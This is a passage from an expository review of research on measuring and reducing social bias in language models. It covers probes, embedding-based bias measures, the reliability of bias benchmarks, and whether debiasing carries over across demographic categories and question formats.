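The choice of text also affects how well a probe can detect a group. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes to identify gender, race, religion or age from the embeddings of six language models. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", every probe had an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned the group, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

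Hai and Li derive the highest AUC any probe can reach. Suppose a share α of the sentences mention the group, and let s be the distance between the two groups' embeddings relative to the spread within each group. Then

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover the cases in which both of the compared sentences mention the group, only one does, or neither does. In the last case the probe can only guess. When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1, and α = 0.3 gives a maximum of 0.755, slightly above the measured scores.

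This drop occurred because the other 70% of the sentences were templates with neutral words such as "person", and the researchers gave them group labels at random, so no probe could predict those labels better than chance. It doesn't mean that the models encode less about gender or race in realistic text. When the researchers instead had a language model rewrite the matched sentences in more natural language, the AUC stayed at 0.984 or higher.

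Hai and Li calculate that, with 300 sentences, even well-separated groups are detectable only if at least 5% or 6% of the sentences mention them. Below that, a score near chance doesn't show whether the model is biased. They suggest that this helps explain why bias tests predict behaviour poorly, since the tests, unlike ordinary text, mention a group in every sentence. This is plausible, but they did not test it on an application. Another limitation is that their probes detect group words, and a model can represent the difference between "he" and "she" without encoding any stereotype about doctors.

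### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They measured how far further training had moved a model from its original version. First, they described each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." This gives a list of 1,000 numbers that has the same meaning in both versions of the model. For each social group, they then calculated

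B = mean distance to negative sentences − mean distance to positive sentences

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the original model

A negative ΔB means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmless data and on data that was half harmful, then blended the two resulting models in different proportions to get seven versions of each, from safe to harmful. They did this once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then compared ΔB with the change in the models' output on three bias benchmarks, for 18 settings in total. The correlation was significant in 15 of them and reached −0.84 for Llama on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with stereotypes. Two of the three exceptions were Gemma models trained with LoRA.

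They also compared ΔB with a baseline that they call SEAT, which uses ordinary cosine similarities. For Llama with all weights retrained, the results were:

| Measure | Correlation, WildGuardMix | AUC, WildGuardMix | Correlation, DecodingTrust | AUC, DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔB with anchor sentences | −0.68 | 0.964 | −0.84 | 0.949 |
| SEAT baseline | −0.45 | 0.778 | −0.45 | 0.753 |
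| Amount of change only | 0.67 | 0.864 | 0.54 | 0.753 |

Here AUC measures how well each method separates cases where bias increased from the rest. In the same paper's main results, ΔB has lower AUCs for these settings, 0.89 and 0.91, still well above the baseline. On the third benchmark, ToxiGen, ΔB was not consistently better than SEAT.

The baseline differs slightly from the SEAT used in the earlier studies because it takes the raw difference in similarity for one group, without dividing by a standard deviation. It therefore avoids the scale problem of the effect size, but it still did worse than ΔB.

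The measure in the last row of the table did at least as well as SEAT, even though it captures only how much a model's embeddings changed, in any direction. This result calls for some caution. The experiment made models more biased by giving them more harmful training, so any measure that tracks the amount of that training will correlate with bias. Jeliński and colleagues did not test whether ΔB can recognize successful debiasing. They warn that a model trained to keep ΔB small would not necessarily behave better.

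### Different things, or one thing measured badly?

There are two ways to read all this disagreement. The tests may measure different things, such as the position of a name in embedding space and the errors of a hate speech detector. Or they may measure the same thing with so much random error that their scores hardly agree. A standard formula from statistics shows how strong the second effect can be:

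observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is not random error. If two tests measure exactly the same bias but each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5.

Some of these tests do seem to have low reliability. Delobelle and colleagues scored BERT on 20 random selections of job titles with different templates, most of which were supposed to add no meaning. If the templates were interchangeable, the selections should have ranked in much the same order with each one. When the scores were computed from the vector for the whole sentence, correlations between templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78. The test word's vector gave more consistent results, but some pairs of templates still had correlations near 0.

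In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) built two tests from the same list of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, to rule out differences in content. One is a sentence-choice test scored like the original CrowS-Pairs. The other uses entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model estimates the probability that "James is a danger to children" follows from "James is queer", and then the probability that it follows from "James is heterosexual". The score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype following from the sentence about an LGBTQ+ person, so 50% is again the ideal.

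Nine models were each debiased in two separate ways, by further training on news about LGBTQ+ people or on tweets from the community. The sentence-choice score moved closer to 50% in 17 of the 18 debiased models, but the entailment score did so in only 10. For the large version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, training on news improved the sentence-choice score from 70.69 to 58.52 but worsened the entailment score from 63.22 to 79.50.

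Random error probably accounts for part of this. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning entailment probabilities into a score, and only five of the 28 pairs of scores had an R² above 0.5. The highest R² between any entailment score and the sentence-choice score was 0.328, a correlation of about 0.57. Two tests of the same thing would correlate at that level if each had a reliability of 0.57. Felkner and colleagues also trained each model for the entailment task only once, so differences between training runs add to the error.

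But in the debiased models, the entailment test consistently found more remaining bias in stereotypes about drug use and about being unnatural, while the sentence-choice test found no more than usual. Random error would not produce the same pattern in model after model, which suggests that the two tests also measure different behaviour. The success of matched word lists in coreference also suggests this, as does the loss of compression's correlation when the text changed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews this research and likewise describes bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

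More words, templates and training runs should make two tests of the same stereotype agree more closely. But they would not help an association test detect the effect of Self-Debias, or of retraining the final layer on balanced biographies, because both change bias without changing the embeddings.

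## Recent language models: one category or question format debiased, others tested

Researchers now often test generative language models on what they write or choose, rather than on their embeddings. Debiasing then raises two similar questions. The first is whether a method that improves a model's answers about gender also improves its answers about religion. The second is whether an improvement on one type of question holds on another. Recent studies have opposite results on the first question and mixed results on the second. Most of the generative models they debiased have 1 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the results may not apply to the far more capable leading models of 2026.

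### One category at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, debiased ten generative models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They targeted one StereoSet category at a time and then tested all four: gender, profession, race and religion. They used the part of StereoSet whose answer choices are whole sentences. For example, the choices after "My neighbor is Hispanic" are "He doesn't speak English", "He went to college and is a teacher" and "Dogs have funny tails."

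They tried four methods:

- Logit steering removes a bias direction from the model's internal vectors in its second-to-last layer. The direction comes from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", much as in Hard-Debias.
- Activation patching does the same in the last five layers.
- BiasEdit trains small networks to change some of the model's weights, so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally probable.
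- Prompt debiasing puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes in front of the text.

This made 160 experiments, each with one result for the target category and three for the others. The main measure, ICAT, combines StereoSet's language modelling score (LMS) with its stereotype score (SS):

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

ICAT, ideally 100, improved significantly in the target category in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%). In the other categories, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 results. Chand and colleagues do not report how many of those 480 results improved significantly, so the two percentages do not show whether side effects were mostly harmful, although most of the average changes were negative.

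A model's ICAT can fall because its LMS falls, even if its preference for stereotypes (SS) stays the same. At an SS of 60, for example, a drop in LMS from 90 to 85 lowers ICAT from 72 to 68. LMS fell, on average, in seven of the ten models. The ICAT for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when debiasing targeted profession and by 3.20 when it targeted race. Such similar drops look more like general damage to the models than like bias moving from one category to another.

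Judged by the stereotype score alone, most of the methods also failed to debias their own targets. BiasEdit lowered the target's score in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Random changes would lower it about half the time. Even BiasEdit's result may overstate its success, because the method trained on StereoSet examples, apparently including some from the test. The other three methods produced little successful debiasing that could have carried over.

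Religion showed the largest side effects, both helpful and harmful. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and occupations, so changing one affects the others. They also point to a simpler explanation, that there are only 78 religion items; a single changed choice moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

### Gains in categories outside the training

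*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a method called HEIMAT, which has four steps:

1. Give the model prompts that describe a person, such as a long-haul truck driver, and end with "this person's gender is widely described as [blank]". Record the five most probable words.
2. Use further prompts to get related words and opposites from the model.
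3. Write sets of prompts that differ only in these group words.
4. Train the model further until its predictions are similar for every prompt in a set.

The last step minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the predictions p₁ to pₙ:

L = (1/n) × sum of D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here p̄ is the average prediction and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much pᵢ differs from p̄. L is 0 when the group word makes no difference to the prediction.

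The researchers trained only on gender and race, then scored the models on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs. BERT's overall score improved from 60.48 to 51.86, where 50 is the ideal. The score of TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, went from 58.16 to 46.22, past the ideal. TinyBERT now preferred the less stereotyped sentence, though by a smaller margin than it had preferred the stereotyped one. These are the scores by category:

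| Category | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | 58.01 → 50.00 | 57.25 → 54.25 | 50.76 → 48.09 |
| Race (trained) | 58.12 → 47.48 | 51.36 → 53.49 | 68.22 → 45.74 |
| Socioeconomic status | 59.93 → 54.07 | 60.47 → 63.37 | 68.02 → 41.28 |
| Nationality | 62.94 → 64.15 | 51.57 → 47.17 | 54.72 → 46.54 |
| Religion | 71.39 → 43.81 | 59.05 → 50.48 | 31.43 → 33.33 |
| Age | 55.23 → 63.22 | 66.52 → 55.17 | 58.62 → 45.98 |
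| Sexual orientation | 67.92 → 45.24 | 75.00 → 71.43 | 47.62 → 65.48 |
| Physical appearance | 63.46 → 58.73 | 46.03 → 58.73 | 47.62 → 49.21 |
| Disability | 61.68 → 58.33 | 86.67 → 75.00 | 56.67 → 48.33 |

Of the 21 scores in untrained categories, 15 moved closer to 50 and six moved further away. These failures are not visible in the overall scores. TinyBERT's overall score improved, for example, although its score for sexual orientation rose from 47.62 to 65.48.

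The starting points explain much of this pattern. Six of the 21 scores started within 6 points of 50, and four of those moved away from it. Of the 15 that started further out, 13 moved closer. This would also happen if the training had reshuffled many of the models' choices without removing any stereotypes, because scores far from 50 have more room to improve. The carry-over may be real, but 15 improvements out of 21 are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

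These results also come from encoders, not from current generative models. The researchers applied HEIMAT to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.30 to 54.07 for gender and from 67.60 to 55.64 for race. But they trained on both categories and report no other categories for that model.

Two further results are hard to interpret. HEIMAT lowered BERT's average SEAT score to 0.183 for gender and 0.237 for race, but without the individual test scores, it is unclear whether names and terms both improved. The comparison with older methods on CrowS-Pairs mixes two baselines. The race scores for INLP and SentenceDebias match those in the survey by Meade et al., where untreated BERT scored 62.33, but the HEIMAT paper lists untreated BERT at 58.12.

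### Why the two studies disagree

| | No Free Lunch | HEIMAT, untrained categories |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten generative models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | Small encoders, about 110 million parameters or fewer |
| Method | Projection, weight edits or prompts | Further training on matched prompts |
| Target | One category at a time | Gender and race together |
| Main measure | ICAT, which includes language ability | Preference for stereotyped sentences only |
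| Results counted | Statistically significant changes | All changes |

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions, which emphasize the failures in one paper and the successes in the other. In the HEIMAT table, six of the 21 untrained scores (29%) got worse, close to the 31.5% in the other study, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because one counts only significant changes.

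Damage to a model's language ability also affects the measures differently. It lowers ICAT, but CrowS-Pairs has no language score, so the same damage can make a model look less biased. The HEIMAT paper checked for damage with GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and BERT's average score hardly changed (79.24 before debiasing, 79.09 after). But the model was trained on each task before being tested on it, which could repair some of the damage.

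HEIMAT's training also resembles its test more closely. It trains a model to make similar predictions when a group word changes, and CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ in a group word. The effect could carry over to groups the training didn't target. The training may also have partly covered some of those groups, because a prompt about race can bring up words for nationalities or religions. In French, the race prompt is even worded in terms of a person's "origine".

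Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models lost more language ability, so HEIMAT's much smaller encoders should have had more side effects, not fewer.

A third experiment supported both conclusions with the same models. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is a neutral option such as "Unknown", while the other half give enough information to answer. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

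With both kinds of question pooled, gender training raised accuracy in every category in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points in Mistral, 7.6 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen, which supports carry-over to other categories. On the ambiguous questions alone, however, it significantly lowered accuracy on physical appearance in all three models, and on sexual orientation and disability in Llama.

The pooled gains may have little to do with bias. The training and test questions had the same form, so the models may have got better at answering BBQ questions. Mistral also learned to follow the required answer format, which raised its rate of valid answers by several points in most categories.

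Debiasing can also lower bias in every category while the same categories remain the most biased. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which produce text through several rounds of refinement instead of word by word. Before debiasing, bias was highest for age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability. Debiasing lowered the average bias, but the ranking of categories stayed much the same (rank correlation of at least 0.72), except in two versions where almost no bias remained.

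### Dialect bias, one text at a time and side by side

Changing the question format is closer to switching between sibling tests, because the stereotype stays the same. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that express the same meaning in African American Vernacular English and in Standard American English. Three language models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the tweets one at a time in one format, and both tweets of a pair together in the other.

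The effect size here is a paired version of Cohen's d:

d = mean of (standard rating − African American rating) / standard deviation of those differences

All three models generally rated the standard tweets more favourably than the African American ones, and the gap was usually larger when they rated the two side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the side-by-side effect sizes were 52% larger on average. Llama 3.1 8B's average side-by-side rating for incoherence was 1.93 for the standard tweets and 3.14 for the African American ones.

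Kondapally and colleagues then debiased Llama by fine-tuning it with LoRA to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard tweet on its own. When the fine-tuned model rated one tweet at a time, the effect size shrank for half of the 12 traits. When it rated the two tweets side by side, the effect size shrank only for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression. These four traits had got worse in the one-at-a-time format, so no trait improved in both formats.

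The results for individual traits are uncertain because the paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, while its results section lists them among those that got worse. It is safer to rely on the broader finding that improvements in one format did not reliably carry over to the other.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the African American tweets and 39% of the standard ones in the one-at-a-time format. After fine-tuning, it refused about 5% and 3%. The researchers left refusals out of the analysis, so the scores before and after may describe different selections of tweets.

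The effect size can also rise while the actual gap shrinks, as in WEAT. Suppose the rating differences in four pairs are 2, 1, 0 and −1 before training, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 afterwards. The average gap halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, but the standard deviation falls from 1.29 to 0.5, so the effect size d rises from 0.39 to 0.50. Some of the traits that seemed to get worse may therefore have had smaller gaps after training. Average ratings before and after fine-tuning would show whether they did.

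Still, there is reason to expect incomplete transfer, because the training rewarded equal scores in separate prompts and never put two tweets in the same prompt. A model can meet that objective and still favour one dialect when both appear together. This matters in hiring, for example, where a program may compare candidates directly.

Measured bias can also vary with question format before any debiasing. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three models the same 360 BBQ gender questions in different formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple-choice questions and the least biased when the models answered in their own words. This was partly because models declined to choose a person more often in free text.

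Debiasing sometimes carries over between formats. *Open-DeBias* (2025) describes a method that trains encoders on multiple-choice questions. The method also moved the CrowS-Pairs scores of DeBERTa and RoBERTa closer to 50, although CrowS-Pairs contains no questions.

### How far the comparison with association tests goes

In both the dialect results and the early results on word vectors, debiasing looks most effective on the test that most resembles it. Hard-Debias guarantees equal similarity to the gender words on its list, but not to names. Fine-tuning on single tweets likewise encourages equal scores for single tweets, but not for pairs of tweets.

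The geometric explanation applies less well to generative models. In an association test, the projection rule gives the exact change in the gap between two groups before any rescaling. A generative model's answer depends on many further calculations and on the rest of the prompt, so the effect of removing a direction from one layer can't be predicted in the same way. Generative models can also refuse, choose "Unknown" or follow an instruction to be fair, which word vectors can't do.

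The comparison is also weaker for categories than for formats, because the mathematics and science tests measure almost the same stereotype, while gender and religion involve different groups and stereotypes. If gender debiasing leaves religious bias unchanged, the method may have done what its designers intended. It failed only if they claimed to reduce bias in general, or if religious bias got worse.

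### Embedding models for hiring

Recruitment software still uses encoders to match candidates to jobs by the similarity of their embeddings. Researchers also still use WEAT. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) cite WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 as supporting evidence in an audit of six generative models for recruitment.

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models on two benchmarks. None of them had gone through debiasing, but four had received further training of two kinds. Binary training teaches a model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts, while distillation teaches it to imitate another model's output. The first benchmark, BiasInBios, gives the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, and Yadav treats a higher value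 as less biased. The second compares how similar a StereoSet context is to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, with 0 as the ideal. In this table, † marks StereoSet scores that were significant at the 0.05 level:

| Model | BiasInBios | Profession | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018 | 0.0094† | −0.0017 | 0.0043 |
| E5-Base, binary training | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 | −0.0199 |
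| E5-Base, distillation | 0.599 | 0.0129† | −0.0004 | 0.0132† | −0.0019 |

The distilled model looks more biased than the original on BiasInBios and on StereoSet's profession and gender items. It looks less biased on race, with a score close to 0. The religion scores are inconclusive because there are only 79 items.

The BiasInBios result may not reflect a change specific to gender. If distillation spreads all biographies further apart, it lowers the similarity between two women's biographies as well as between a man's and a woman's. When Yadav subtracted the average embedding or removed the strongest directions, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed. A better measure would compare similarity across genders with similarity within each gender.

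Yadav also corrected a statistical error similar to SEAT's treatment of repeated names. An earlier analysis had counted up to 290 million pairs of biographies in a single profession as independent observations, which made a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity look overwhelmingly significant. The corrected analysis instead compares models across 28 professions. It leaves out two other models, trained on a list of occupations, because Yadav could not rerun them. In preliminary results, one of them ranked best on StereoSet and worst on BiasInBios, but Yadav does not treat that disagreement as established.
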